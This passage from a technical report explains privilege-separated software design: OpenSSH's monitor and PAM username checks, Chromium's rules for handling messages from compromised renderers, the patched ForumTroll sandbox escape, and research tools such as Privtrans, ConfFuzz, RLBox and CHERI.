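Version 10.3, released in April 2026, fixed another problem, which a change on the maintenance branch for version 10.2 had introduced (OpenSSH, 2026). A client can make several login requests on one connection, and if a module changed the username between requests, PAM could end up using a different one from the rest of the server. NetBSD's copy of the 10.3 code compares PAM's current username with the initial one the server recorded and rejects the login if they differ, so a module that rewrites the name partway through still causes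 a refusal.

### Exact match or same account?

Alexander Bokovoy suggested another rule in the discussion of the Fedora failures. The server would look up the name that PAM returns and compare that account's user ID with the ID in the account record it already holds. The name's spelling could then change as long as it led to the same account.

| What the server does with PAM's name | New spelling of the same account | Name of a different account |
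|---|---|---|
| Ignores it, as before 10.1 | Allows the login | Logs the user in to the account first requested, although PAM approved another |
| Requires an exact match | Refuses the login | Refuses the login |
| Requires the same user ID | Allows the login | Refuses the login |
| Adopts it, as su or sudo could | Allows the login | Logs the user in to the account PAM approved |

Some administrators want the last of these results. In an old request to the OpenSSH developers, Hedeland described a network where users had accounts on a RADIUS server, a central service that checks passwords. A PAM module mapped all their names to one local account. OpenSSH 3.8.1 rejected these users as "illegal" because their original names did not exist on the machine. Comparing user IDs would not help them, since OpenSSH would have no original local account to compare with.

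When OpenSSH still ignored PAM's changes to usernames, a contributor to the FreeBSD Forums agreed that such changes had several legitimate uses and that the server must treat the worker as possibly hostile. The contributor suggested that OpenSSH could compare the names and either log a warning or drop the connection. They thought administrators could usually get the same result as PAM's changes by translating names in the system's identity service, which programs use to look up accounts. That would keep the translation out of PAM, but the later failures with SSSD show that requiring an exact match can also cause trouble for systems whose names come from such a service.

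Exact matching needs no extra lookup, and its errors result in refused logins, which users report at once, while a login to the wrong account may go unnoticed. User IDs are also an imperfect test of identity, because an administrator can give two accounts the same ID, while the server's lists of allowed and denied users refer to names.

Even so, comparing user IDs is better where names come from a central directory, because the kernel grants rights by number. It is also a better safeguard against a repeat of the 2015 flaw. Trevisan's original patch compared PAM's name with the monitor's stored username. In 2015 the worker could overwrite that stored username, and PAM then used the new one, so the names would have matched and the attack would have succeeded. Bokovoy's comparison uses the account record, which the worker had not changed and which determined who was logged in. It would have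 detected two different users and refused the login.

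## Chromium: messages from a compromised renderer

Chromium is the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome and several other browsers. Its monitor is the browser process, which is privileged and runs outside any sandbox. Its workers are the renderers, separate sandboxed processes that run web pages and can do very little on their own.

Handling requests safely is harder for the browser process than for OpenSSH's monitor. An OpenSSH monitor serves one connection and guards a few secrets, while a single browser process serves every page the user has open, which may include both the user's bank and an attacker's page. The browser process must determine which page each request is for. It also can't respond to a bad request by terminating itself, because that would close the whole browser.

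### Messages as system calls

Chromium's *IPC Reviews* page compares the browser process to an operating system's kernel, and the messages it accepts to system calls. For example, a renderer's sandbox stops it from opening network connections, so it has to send a message to get an image loaded. A kernel has to withstand calls from any program, and its developers cannot fix a flaw by asking programs not to exploit it. The browser process is in the same position once an attacker controls a renderer. Chromium's *Security rules* include "Always assume a compromised renderer."

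The messages travel through Mojo, Chromium's IPC system. Developers group related messages into an interface and describe it in a file that lists each message, its arguments and its reply. Mojo uses the file to unpack incoming messages and reject any that do not match the description. The files also put most of the request interface in one form that people can read. They must pass a security review, which the Chromium project gives as a reason for sending messages through Mojo.

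### The cookie request

Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser, often to show that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies a user's login cookie for a bank may be able to use the account without the password.

The *IPC Reviews* page gives the example of an interface called CookieJar, whose one message, GetCookies, takes a web address and returns the cookies for it. A normal renderer only sends the address of a page it is displaying, so a renderer showing the user's email never requests the bank's cookies. An attacker who controls the renderer can send any address, including the bank's.

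The hostile message is well-formed, its address is real, and the browser process returns the right cookies for that address. The browser process is a confused deputy because it uses its access to every site's cookies on behalf of a page that should get only its own site's cookies. It also relies on forgeable state, since the renderer's claim is its only evidence that the address belongs to the page.

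*Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, 2022, who sign with their Chromium usernames), the reviewers' manual, shows how to repair a similar request. Its example is an interface that lets a page save data in the browser. In the weak version, the renderer sends the data together with the page's origin, the scheme (such as https), host name and port that browsers use to tell one source of web content from another. In the better version, the renderer sends only the data. The browser process already has a record of each document's origin, and it gives each document its own connection, which works like one of Hardy's capabilities. A compromised renderer can still save whatever data it likes, but only under its own origin, because the message has no field for an origin.

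According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, the browser process gives a renderer a restricted cookie manager that covers only origins within the renderer's own site. The renderer cannot read that site's cookies if they are marked HttpOnly, because websites use this mark to hide cookies from scripts on their pages. Mojo also omits cookies from the web responses it passes to renderers.

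### Where the browser process gets the origin

The repair works only if the browser process has recorded the correct origin and different sites use different renderers. If a bank's page and an attacker's page shared a renderer, it would properly hold connections for both, and an attacker who took it over could use the bank's connection.

Site Isolation addresses this problem by keeping sites in separate processes. On desktop computers, Chromium aims to do this for every site. Phones have less memory, so on Android only some sites get their own process, mainly those where the user has entered a password. Chromium lists the resulting gaps, including some storage requests for which the check on a shared renderer cannot protect even the isolated sites.

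The record depends partly on the renderer. When a page finishes loading, the renderer reports what it has loaded, and the browser process checks the report and kills the renderer if it could not have loaded that page. The threat model describes work to calculate the origin in the browser process before this point, so that it no longer has to check the renderer's report. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* also warns of "subtle races" (errors that depend on the timing of events) in reading the recorded origin. The browser process's record is still much better evidence than an origin in a message, but developers have to maintain it carefully.

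An attacker can use a cookie without reading it. When a browser requests a page from the bank, it attaches the bank's cookies, and the bank may act on the request. A website can mark a cookie SameSite so that the browser attaches it only to requests from the site's own pages. The threat model lists SameSite cookies as unprotected against a compromised renderer, which might send a request as though it came from the bank's own pages. It also lists protection against forged user gestures as work in progress. Some actions, such as opening a popup window, require a click from the user, and a compromised renderer may be able to report clicks that never happened.

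### Data that presumes a privilege

The style guide generalizes the cookie example into a rule that developers should not send "privilege-presuming data", meaning data that amounts to a claim to some right. The main example is an origin. The guide describes requiring a renderer to send its origin to the browser process in a message as a conceptual error and quite possibly a vulnerability.

Some messages have to include such data, for instance because a renderer may legitimately deal with more than one origin on the same site. The browser process then has to verify the value before using it. It does this with ChildProcessSecurityPolicy, a component that records what each renderer may access and checks, for example, whether a process may use data belonging to a given origin. If the check fails, the browser process should ignore the message and terminate the renderer.

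Removing the data is safer than checking it, because every function that receives the data must perform the check, and the check itself can be wrong. Chrome's developers are still improving the checks. Bawa (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that they have begun moving ChildProcessSecurityPolicy to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and have eliminated almost all the cases in which a security check failed because it lacked necessary information.

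The browser process should also distrust suggested file names. When a page offers a download, the renderer may suggest a name for the file, but a compromised renderer could suggest a path to a file that the computer runs at every login. The style guide recommends that the browser process kill the renderer if the suggested name contains a path, since a normal renderer would never send one. Otherwise, the browser process should remove dangerous features from the name, such as leading dots, and then add a folder of its own choosing in front.

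The review manual recommends a special type for file names that rejects attempts to reach another folder, so that developers do not each have to write these checks. Passing the renderer an open file, as OpenSSH's monitor does with terminals, is often better still because the renderer's sandbox can then be stricter.

### The privileged side decides

The style guide says that only the browser process should control policy, which covers sizes, addresses, permissions, URLs, origins and anything else that limits what a renderer may do. Ideally, a renderer asks for a capability, and the browser process applies its policy and returns a suitably limited one. The browser process also decides how long the capability lasts.

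Developers most easily break this rule with unfinished features, which they often add to Chrome but leave switched off for most users. If the renderer checks the switch, an attacker who controls the renderer can skip the check and use code that nobody has finished securing. The guide therefore requires the check to be in the process with the power to carry out the feature.

A developer can sometimes enforce policy by splitting an interface. The review manual gives the example of a network interface that lets a renderer load web addresses and also contains a message for monitoring and changing network requests, which browser extensions need. The manual recommends moving that message to a separate interface that only trusted callers receive. A renderer then cannot send the message, and the code that handles it doesn't have to check whether the caller is trusted.

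### Less state to keep in step

OpenSSH's monitor enforces the order of requests with a table of flags, whereas Chromium's guides prefer interfaces that make the wrong order impossible. In dcheng and colleagues' example, a video service has one message to initialize it and another to decode a frame. A comment in the interface file says that initialization must come first, but a hostile renderer can ignore it. The better version has a single message that takes the settings and returns a decoder, and only the decoder accepts frames. The renderer therefore has nowhere to send a frame until the browser process has set up a decoder.

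The manual applies the same idea to counting. Suppose a renderer can ask the browser to keep it running, and the interface has one message that raises the count of such requests and another that lowers it. A hostile renderer could lower the count more times than it had raised it, pushing it below zero. The manual instead recommends opening a connection for each request and lowering the count when that connection closes, which the renderer can make happen only once per connection.

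With this approach, the browser process has many small objects that each exist for as long as some connection does, and they can outlive the things they use. The style guide describes a common mistake in which such an object keeps a pointer to the page it belongs to. If the page closes while messages are still waiting, the result can be a use-after-free like the one Jodeit found in OpenSSH. The guide recommends ready-made classes that tie the object to its page, or a kind of pointer that shows when its target is gone.

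### Types with no invalid values

A developer can also design a message's arguments so that a renderer cannot send meaningless values. These examples come from the style guide and the two documents on IPC review.

| Weak design | Contradiction it allows | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| A list of numbers for a point in space | Two numbers, or four | A type with exactly three fields |
| Separate lists of red, green and blue values | Lists of different lengths | One list of pixels, each with all its colors |
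| Text and a separate figure for its length | A figure that does not match the text | The text alone |
| A success flag and an optional token | Success without a token | A type that holds either a token or an error |

In the third example, the message sends the same fact twice. dcheng and colleagues warn that different parts of the code may then rely on different copies, which is how the OpenSSH username flaw arose. The table's designs help because Mojo can reject a malformed message before it reaches the developer's code. But they only guarantee that a message is well formed, so a compromised renderer can still send a well-formed request for the bank's cookies.

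Types also offer no protection if the message changes after the check. Mojo sends large messages through shared memory to save time, and the renderer may still be able to write to that memory while the browser process reads it. A hostile renderer could pass the check with a harmless value and then replace it. Under the style guide, developers should copy such data before they process it.

### Ending the renderer

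When the browser process receives a message that a normal renderer could never send, it should report the message as bad, which terminates the renderer. The style guide advises against repairing the data or continuing without it. Extra code for impossible cases makes the real rules harder to see, and the renderer is almost certainly under an attacker's control. The user loses a page, but the rest of the browser keeps running.

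Chromium's developers have another tool for cases that should be impossible, a macro called CHECK that stops the current process if a condition is false. The guide forbids using it on messages from untrusted processes, because a compromised renderer could crash the browser by sending a message that fails the test.

Reporting a bad message does not stop the function handling it, so the developer also has to return from the function at once. The guide calls forgetting this "a surprisingly common bug". Without the return, the browser process ends the renderer but still uses the data it has just found to be bad.

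### What reviewers ask

An IPC reviewer must approve a change to an interface file before it becomes part of Chromium. This review is separate from the security review of a new feature as a whole. The IPC reviewer examines each message in detail, assuming that the attacker fully controls the less trusted process.

Reviewers start with the interface and ask whether the request should exist. A message that lets a renderer create a file at a suitably limited path may be acceptable. One that lets it open any file on the machine would defeat the purpose of the sandbox, and the manual says Chrome never allows it. Next, reviewers read the code that handles the message and look for assumptions a hostile sender could break. They ask what happens if a size is negative, if calls arrive out of order or more than once, or if the renderer makes up an ID that matches someone else's data. Finally, they try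 to move checks out of individual functions and into shared types.

The reviewer often knows little about the feature, which dcheng and colleagues consider useful because a point that confuses the reviewer will probably confuse later developers too. For example, if the code assumes that two lists have the same length, the reviewer should ask the author what guarantees this, and the author should put the answer in a comment.

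Reviewers also refuse to approve messages that nothing uses yet, because they need to see where the data comes from and what the browser process does with it. According to the manual, reviewers missed at least one sandbox escape because they could not tell that renderers would have access to a new interface.

Chromium's tools can require an IPC reviewer's approval only for changes to the interface files and the code that converts their types. A developer can change how the browser process handles an existing message without touching either. In principle such a change still needs review, but the tools do not enforce this. The manual acknowledges the gap in a footnote.

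### Operation ForumTroll

In mid-March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections. Clicking a link in an email and opening the page in Chrome was enough to infect a computer. The emails looked like invitations to a forum called Primakov Readings, and Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* (2025) names media outlets, educational institutions and government organizations in Russia as the targets. Kaspersky judged that the attackers were state-sponsored and that their goal was espionage. It later found that the attackers' malware shared code with spyware from the Italian company Memento Labs, and concluded that they had used that company's tools.

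The attackers needed one exploit to run their code in the renderer and another to escape the sandbox. Kaspersky obtained only the second, because getting the first would have meant waiting for more attacks and leaving users exposed.

The escape used CVE-2025-2783, a flaw involving handles, the numbers Windows programs use to refer to files, processes and threads. A process can use only its own handles, and a renderer lacks the rights to give one to another process, so the browser process copies it on the renderer's behalf. A few special handle values mean "the current process" or "the current thread", so the object they refer to depends on which process or thread uses them.

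According to Kaspersky's October 2025 analysis, *Mem3nt0 mori*, Chromium's IPC code checked for one of these special values but not for the others. When the browser process copied an unchecked value for a renderer, "current" referred to the browser process itself. The renderer received a working handle to part of the browser process, and the attackers used it to run their own code there.

Kaspersky said that the exploit did nothing obviously malicious or forbidden. As in Hardy's story, the operating system applied the program's authority rather than its caller's.

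### Below the reviewed messages

The flaw was in the transport, the code beneath Mojo's interfaces that delivers every message and its accompanying handles. A developer could have followed all the rules about origins, file names and order, and a reviewer could have checked every interface file, without finding it. Those rules cover the requests made in messages, and they work only if the transport itself doesn't hand over anything it shouldn't.

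The principle behind the rules would still have helped, because a type that could hold only a real handle would have excluded every special value, instead of only the one the programmers had thought to exclude. The browser process made a permitted request to Windows with a value that meant something different from what the programmers expected. It did not misuse its memory, so Rust alone would probably not have prevented the flaw. Gough, an engineer on Chrome's security team, calls it a logic bug in the talk abstract *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* and predicts that only such bugs will remain once developers have fixed the memory errors.

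Google released a fix on 25 March 2025 in its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2025). The notice, as quoted in Truță's *Google Releases Urgent Chrome Update to Thwart Espionage Exploit* (2025), lists a single security fix. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) describes the flaw only as an "incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances in Mojo" on Windows. Kaspersky believed the fix blocked the whole attack, even though the flaw that let the attackers into the renderer was still unknown.

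Firefox's developers then searched their own IPC code and found a similar pattern. Mozilla (2025) announced a fix for the vulnerability, CVE-2025-2857, on 27 March. A compromised child process could get the parent process to return "an unintentionally powerful handle", again only on Windows. Firefox and Chrome have separate IPC code, so the common cause was an old Windows feature that neither project's programmers had fully allowed for.

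Chrome soon had a second flaw of this type. Its CVE record, *CVE-2025-4609* (CVE Program, 2025), has almost the same description as the first, and Chrome 136 fixed it in May 2025. This time an outside researcher reported the flaw, and Google paid a $250,000 reward, according to *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* (Paganini, 2025). Gough says the team did further analysis and hardening after the two fixes. Chromium's published security rules now include one on how to deal with Windows handles.

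### Counting escapes in 2026

The number of known browser flaws rose sharply in 2026 because AI models became good at finding them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Chrome 151 fixed another 370 (Google, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026), and Chrome 152 fixed 327 (Google, August 2026).

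These totals include every kind of security bug, and Google does not give a separate figure for sandbox escapes through IPC. Many of the bugs affect only the renderer or the graphics code. Individual records are more informative because they often state that the attacker must already have compromised the renderer. Security Point Break's *Google Patches Five Critical Chrome Webrowser Bugs* (2026) found that four of the five critical flaws in a June update required such a compromise.

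One of the AI-found bugs was a sandbox escape that had been in Chromium for more than 13 years. A compromised renderer could trick the browser process into reading local files. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* (2026) identifies the bug as CVE-2026-3545, and OSV's *CVE-2026-3545* (2026) attributes it to insufficient data validation in navigation code. IPC reviewers look for this kind of request, but they missed this one for years. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4451* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the same part of Chrome that followed within weeks.

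Severity ratings do not make the flaws much easier to count, because the number of critical escapes would be very different under the standard CVSS scale than under Chromium's own ratings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17803* (2026) describes a flaw in the feature for saving files to Google Drive that could let a compromised renderer escape the sandbox. It scores 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, which is "critical", but Chromium's developers rate it "medium". Averlon's *CVE-2026-14109* lists a 2026 flaw in Mojo itself that also scores 9.6, but Chromium rates it "low".

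Firefox shows the same surge. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. In four of the twelve bug reports Mozilla also published, a compromised content process, Firefox's version of a renderer, attacks the privileged parent process. In one, the parent would decode any image the content process sent as wallpaper, which would be dangerous if the image decoder had a bug. In another, a special numeric value crossed the process boundary and the parent could treat it as a pointer, a problem similar to the one with Windows handles. Mozilla chose the twelve reports somewhat arbitrarily, so they can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are.

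Most of the bugs in the 2026 surge already existed, and the developers have now removed them, so the surge does not mean that browsers became less safe that year. The counts show that earlier methods had missed many bugs. Mozilla says that fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input and watches for crashes, rarely finds sandbox escapes, and that AI analysis covers this surface much more thoroughly. Nobody can tell from the number of bugs found how many remain, and Mozilla says it has not yet found them all.

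Failed attacks are better evidence about a design. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes in the parent process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behavior. Mozilla's developers then froze the prototypes by default instead of continuing to fix the escapes one at a time. When the developers later read the logs of their AI bug hunts, they found many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the frozen prototypes had blocked.

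## Existing programs split into compartments: what interface testing found

The developers of OpenSSH and Chromium designed their requests by hand, one message at a time. Few projects can spare the effort this takes. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched 1,520 popular Debian packages for *SoK*, their review of the field, and found at most 56 programs split this way. Researchers have therefore built tools that split an existing program with little help from its programmers.

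### Monitors generated from source code

Brumley and Song (2004) presented Privtrans, an early tool of this kind for C programs. The programmer marks privileged variables and functions with the annotation "priv", and Privtrans generates the source code for two new programs, a monitor and a worker.

Privtrans decides what belongs in the monitor by following the marked data through the code. Any variable that could receive a privileged value becomes privileged too, and any call that takes or returns such a value becomes a request to the monitor. A second annotation, "unpriv", releases data that the worker is allowed to have. For example, if a file holds both a public key and its private key, the monitor can give the worker the public key and keep the private one. If the programmer forgets to mark a privileged operation, the worker tries to perform it without the necessary rights and fails,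 so testing usually reveals the mistake.

Privileged values stay in the monitor. The network tool ping, for instance, needs a raw socket, which only root can create. When the worker requests one, the monitor creates the socket, stores its file descriptor in a table and replies with a random number. This number is an opaque reference, which means the worker can use it to refer to the descriptor but cannot read or change the descriptor itself. To set an option on the socket, the worker sends the number back and the monitor looks it up. If the number is not in the table, the monitor aborts the operation.

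OpenSSH's monitor hands over the actual file descriptor when it creates a terminal. Brumley and Song decided against this because a monitor that hands over a descriptor can no longer control its use. Their monitor keeps the descriptor, so it could, for example, limit how many packets ping sends.

Opaque references prevent an intruder from inventing a socket or a key, but an intruder who takes over the worker also gets every reference the worker holds. The intruder can then make any request that accepts those references, unless the monitor has a policy against it. Brumley and Song describe how to derive one such policy automatically from the program's control flow, which determines the order in which privileged calls can occur. The monitor refuses calls in any other order. The policy is much like OpenSSH's table of permitted requests, but looser, because it allows a call inside a loop to repeat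 forever.

Programmers have to write most other policies themselves. For instance, control flow does not show that the worker must become the same user who passed the password check. OpenSSH failed to enforce this rule in 2015.

Brumley and Song tried Privtrans on six pieces of software, and none needed more than four annotations. OpenSSH needed two, and the result was comparable to the version that Provos and colleagues had split by hand. In ping, a single annotation took about an hour and a half to place and turned 31 calls into requests to the monitor. The split slowed the web server thttpd by 6%, the encryption library OpenSSL by 15% and ping by 46%. These results are encouraging, but the reported time covers only the annotations, not any policy restricting the requests. In OpenSSL, for example, the monitor kept the private key and used it on request. An intruder in the worker could not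 copy the key, but without a further policy could still ask the monitor to decrypt other messages.

### When a function call becomes a hostile request

Privtrans copies data between the two processes. According to *SoK*, later research moved toward shared memory and requests that behave like ordinary function calls. These need fewer changes to the program, but the shift reduced both security and performance. Many of the later tools also split programs along existing boundaries, such as the one between an application and an image library.

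Nobody designed the boundary between an application and its library to keep an attacker out. Inside a single process, the application has little reason to check a pointer or a length that comes from the library, because a hostile library could overwrite the application's memory anyway. Once a tool has isolated the library, an attacker who controls it has to attack the application through the function calls between the two, and any value the application doesn't check could let the attacker in.

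Lefeuvre and colleagues call the resulting flaws compartment interface vulnerabilities, in which one part of a split program trusts data, or an order of calls, that a hostile part controls. They distinguish safeboxes from sandboxes. A safebox protects a trusted component, such as one that holds keys, from the rest of the program, so hostile requests arrive as calls, as in OpenSSH. A sandbox confines an untrusted component, such as an image-parsing library. The trusted application usually calls the library, and the hostile data comes back in the results.

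A sandboxed library can also make requests through callbacks, which are functions the application provides for the library to call. The image program ImageMagick gives libghostscript, a library with a history of serious bugs, a callback for delivering text messages. The library supplies the message, its length and its destination, and ImageMagick copies the text there without sufficient checks. The Cali framework can run libghostscript in a separate process, but it still forwards the callback. A compromised library could therefore write any data into ImageMagick's memory, any number of times, which defeats the purpose of the sandbox.

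The operating system can also be the attacker. Some programs run in hardware enclaves meant to keep their data secret even from the kernel, but they still need system calls to open files and allocate memory. In an Iago attack, a malicious kernel answers those calls with values chosen to make the program damage itself. Programmers designed the system-call interface to protect the kernel from programs, and it offers little protection in the other direction.

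### Eight kinds of flaw and one testing tool

Lefeuvre and colleagues divide interface flaws into three classes (data leakage, data corruption and temporal violations) with eight subclasses. They built a testing tool, ConfFuzz, that looks for five of the eight subclasses.

| Class | Flaw | What the trusted part does wrong | What ConfFuzz does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Exposed addresses | Reveals where its data is in memory | Does not test |
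| Leakage | Exposed confidential data | Shares too much, or shares memory it has not cleared | Does not test |
| Corruption | Corrupted pointer | Follows an address from the hostile part | Substitutes invalid addresses |
| Corruption | Corrupted index | Uses a size or position from the hostile part | Raises or lowers numbers, or substitutes extreme ones |
| Corruption | Corrupted object | Uses text or a structure with invalid contents | Changes bytes, or substitutes another object |
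| Temporal | Order of calls | Relies on an order it does not enforce | Skips some calls |
| Temporal | Corrupted lock | Relies on a lock the hostile part can change | Changes locks in shared memory |
| Temporal | Check, then use | Reads a shared value again after checking it | Does not test |

The last flaw is usually called time-of-check-to-time-of-use. Chromium's rule that developers must copy shared data before processing it guards against this.

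ConfFuzz is a fuzzer that works inside a program instead of feeding it strange files or network traffic. The tester chooses a boundary in an ordinary, unsplit program and which side to treat as hostile. ConfFuzz uses the program's debugging information to identify which functions are called across the boundary and what types of data they carry. It then runs the program on a normal task and alters data as it crosses, including arguments, return values and any data the two sides share.

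ConfFuzz at first alters data at every crossing between compartments. When new crashes become rare, it interferes less with the early crossings so that the program gets further before crashing. A separate tool, Address Sanitizer, detects memory errors. ConfFuzz discards crashes that occur in the hostile component, merges those with the same stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the crash) and tries to find the smallest set of alterations that reproduces each one. It also varies the altered value slightly, and if the faulty memory address moves by the same amount, an attacker could probably choose that address.

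### 629 potential vulnerabilities

Lefeuvre and colleagues tested 25 applications and 36 interfaces in 39 scenarios. In 31 scenarios the hostile component was in a sandbox, and in eight the trusted component was in a safebox. They took 16 of the scenarios from earlier work on 12 splitting frameworks, only two of which offered any protection against interface flaws.

The 15,371 crashes ConfFuzz produced correspond to 629 distinct potential vulnerabilities, 379 in sandbox scenarios and 250 in safebox scenarios. Only three scenarios had none. More than three quarters had at least one flaw that let the hostile part write to the trusted part's memory. Every safebox had at least one that let the attacker read from an address of their choice, which is serious because a safebox is meant to keep secrets.

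The encryption program GPG accounts for 105 of the 250 safebox flaws, largely because its encryption library and the rest of the program share a memory allocator. The allocator is the code that assigns and frees memory. A hostile component that can call it, or corrupt the values passed to it, can disrupt memory that belongs to the other component.

### Few functions do not mean few flaws

The number of functions in an interface did not predict the number of flaws (the correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value). Apache's interface for add-on modules has a single function, yet ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there, the second-highest count in the study. An interface for writing XML files with the library libxml2 has 47 functions, and ConfFuzz found no flaws in it.

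The objects that cross the boundary mattered much more. Apache passes each module a record of the current web request, which has more than 75 fields. Over 60% of these are pointers, many to other complicated structures such as memory pools and server data. Most modules need only a small part of the record. One tested module uses a separate library to convert Markdown text. When Lefeuvre and colleagues put the boundary around the library instead of the module, ConfFuzz found 5.5 times fewer flaws, although isolating either gives comparable protection.

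The libxml2 interface had no flaws because data moves in only one direction. The application passes statistics to the library, which writes them to a file and returns nothing. Lefeuvre and colleagues also checked the interface by hand and found no flaws. A logging library used by the program su had no flaws for the same reason.

Provos and colleagues cited the small number of valid requests as an advantage of OpenSSH's design, but these results suggest that the contents of each request matter at least as much. OpenSSH also does well on contents, because its messages carry copied values rather than pointers into a shared structure. With 39 scenarios, the correlation does not rule out a modest relationship, and it compares unrelated programs. Within a single interface, removing a request still removes any flaws in that request.

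### OpenSSL, sudo and Nginx

Researchers have often used OpenSSL to demonstrate safeboxes, because it is complicated, faces the network and handles private keys. Some frameworks isolate the whole library, while others isolate only the functions that use the keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested both approaches and could extract keys from each by exploiting a single flaw.

Isolating the whole library leaves a large interface whose functions share complicated structures with the application. The internal interface is much smaller, but its encryption function lets the caller choose the memory addresses of the key, input and output. The function has no record of where the keys should be, so it cannot detect an improper request. Privtrans avoids this particular problem because the worker sends an opaque reference, and the monitor uses it to look up the key in its own table.

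ConfFuzz found five flaws in the functions that sudo uses to check passwords. One was a memory error that a very short password could trigger even in the ordinary program, which is not split into compartments. The error had been there for about a decade when the developers learned of it from this study, and it is now listed as CVE-2022-43995.

Nginx, a popular web server, is different because its developers split it by hand long ago. Worker processes handle web traffic, and a privileged master process manages them. To make the server more reliable, the master releases any lock that a worker held when it crashed, so that the other workers can continue. But the lock is in shared memory, so a compromised worker could alter it before crashing and cause the master to corrupt its own memory. This flaw had been in Nginx for about ten years. Lefeuvre and colleagues rate its impact as low because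 the attacker would have little control over the result.

### Why a few extra checks are often not enough

Adding a missing check fixes some of these flaws, but others have no good place for one. For instance, a hostile network library can pass corrupted data to cURL, which forwards it to OpenSSL without using it. OpenSSL then crashes, although it never communicates directly with the hostile library. cURL receives the data first but may lack the information to check whether it is valid for OpenSSL. In a third of the sandbox scenarios, the hostile component crashed more than one other component.

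About 42% of the crashes needed more than one alteration. Often the hostile part reported an error and also corrupted data that the program then used while handling the error. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore recommend that programs copy and check incoming data before doing anything else, including looking at error codes.

Most of their other recommendations are changes to the interface itself. Each side should manage its own memory, and the trusted side should allocate any buffer that both will use, so that it knows the buffer's size. If a structure is too complicated to check, the trusted side should keep it and offer a few safe operations on it. For OpenSSL's keys, the encryption functions would have to start tracking where valid keys are. If no such change is possible, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

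Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that components exchange file paths and each open the file themselves, because the C library's file objects are hard to share safely. But a privileged component that opens whatever path it receives may repeat the mistake of Hardy's compiler. Passing a file descriptor, as OpenSSH and Chromium do, avoids both problems where the system supports it.

### What the fuzzing cannot establish

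ConfFuzz can show that an interface has a flaw, but not that it is safe. It tests only the functions that a chosen task uses. In some scenarios that was all of them, and in others it was fewer than one in ten. However, in a scenario that RLBox's developers had already secured with hand-written checks for their own tool, ConfFuzz found every flaw they had addressed and one more, which was due to a difference between library versions.

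The testing also detects a flaw only when something crashes. The OpenSSH monitor that accepted a second username in 2015 would not have crashed, and neither would a browser process that returned the wrong site's cookies. The 629 flaws are therefore mostly memory errors, and they do not show how many well-formed requests a hostile component could misuse.

The total could also overstate the real danger. Most of the tested programs were not split at these boundaries, and some frameworks would block some of the attacks. Many of the crashes come from null pointers, which usually let an attacker stop the program but not take it over. Several crashes can also share one cause, since most of an interface's flaws often trace back to a handful of objects. The study is mainly evidence about what happens when developers isolate a component without changing its interface. It is much weaker evidence about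 interfaces designed for a hostile caller.

### RLBox: making the compiler demand a check

Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues developed RLBox to isolate the libraries that Firefox uses for images, sound, video and compression (*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020). These libraries run inside the renderer, which has full access to the website it displays. If that website is the user's webmail, a bug in an image library could give an attacker control of the email account.

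RLBox labels all data from the isolated library as "tainted". The label is part of the value's C++ type, so the compiler can restrict how the value is used. A program may add two tainted numbers, and the result is also tainted. A program that bases a decision on a tainted number will not compile until the developer writes a function that validates the number. RLBox automatically ensures that every tainted pointer points into the library's own memory.

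Narayan and colleagues also had to deal with values that change after a check. When Firefox decodes a JPEG image, it checks the current row number and later reads it again to decide where to write the pixels. A compromised library could change the number between the check and the second read. RLBox can copy a value before validation, or "freeze" it by keeping a private copy and making sure the original has not changed when Firefox uses it. Developers must also register each callback the library may use, and can withdraw it when the library should no longer need it.

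Isolating a library took, on average, a little over two days and 180 lines of code. Across six libraries, RLBox inserted 138 pointer checks and identified 100 places where a developer had to validate data. Developers could cover those places with 35 short functions, since many needed the same check. Pages loaded 3% more slowly with one isolation method and 13% with another.

Those 35 functions were the hardest part of the work, because the developer has to know what a valid value is. For the row number, the developer could check that the resulting position leaves room for a row of pixels in Firefox's buffer, or that the number does not exceed the height of the image, as the library's specification guarantees. RLBox cannot verify that either check is right, and its security argument depends on every such check being right. A developer can also remove the taint without any check, which is useful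 during the conversion but dangerous if left in the code by mistake.

Still, reviewing 35 short functions is much easier than searching a browser for missing checks. Narayan and colleagues admit that they made numerous mistakes when they tried to secure these boundaries by hand, and discovered many of them only after building RLBox.

### CHERI: pointers that nobody can forge

CHERI changes the processor instead. *PoisonCap* (2026) explains that CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it covers and the permitted operations, and has a tag that shows it is genuine. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it, and the processor checks it at every use. A hostile component therefore cannot forge a pointer to another component's memory.

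Lefeuvre and colleagues assess both systems against their eight kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | RLBox | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed addresses | Blocks pointers to the application's memory, but not addresses left in uncleared memory | Not covered |
| Exposed confidential data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Corrupted pointer | Confines pointers to the sandbox | Prevents forgery, though some code needs changes |
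| Corrupted index | Requires a check that the developer writes | Stops access outside the permitted range |
| Corrupted object | Checks some types and requires a check for the rest | Stops only the memory errors that result |
| Order of calls | Helps developers control callbacks, but they must find the problem | Not covered |
| Corrupted lock | Not covered | Not covered |
| Check, then use | Copies the value before the check | Not covered |

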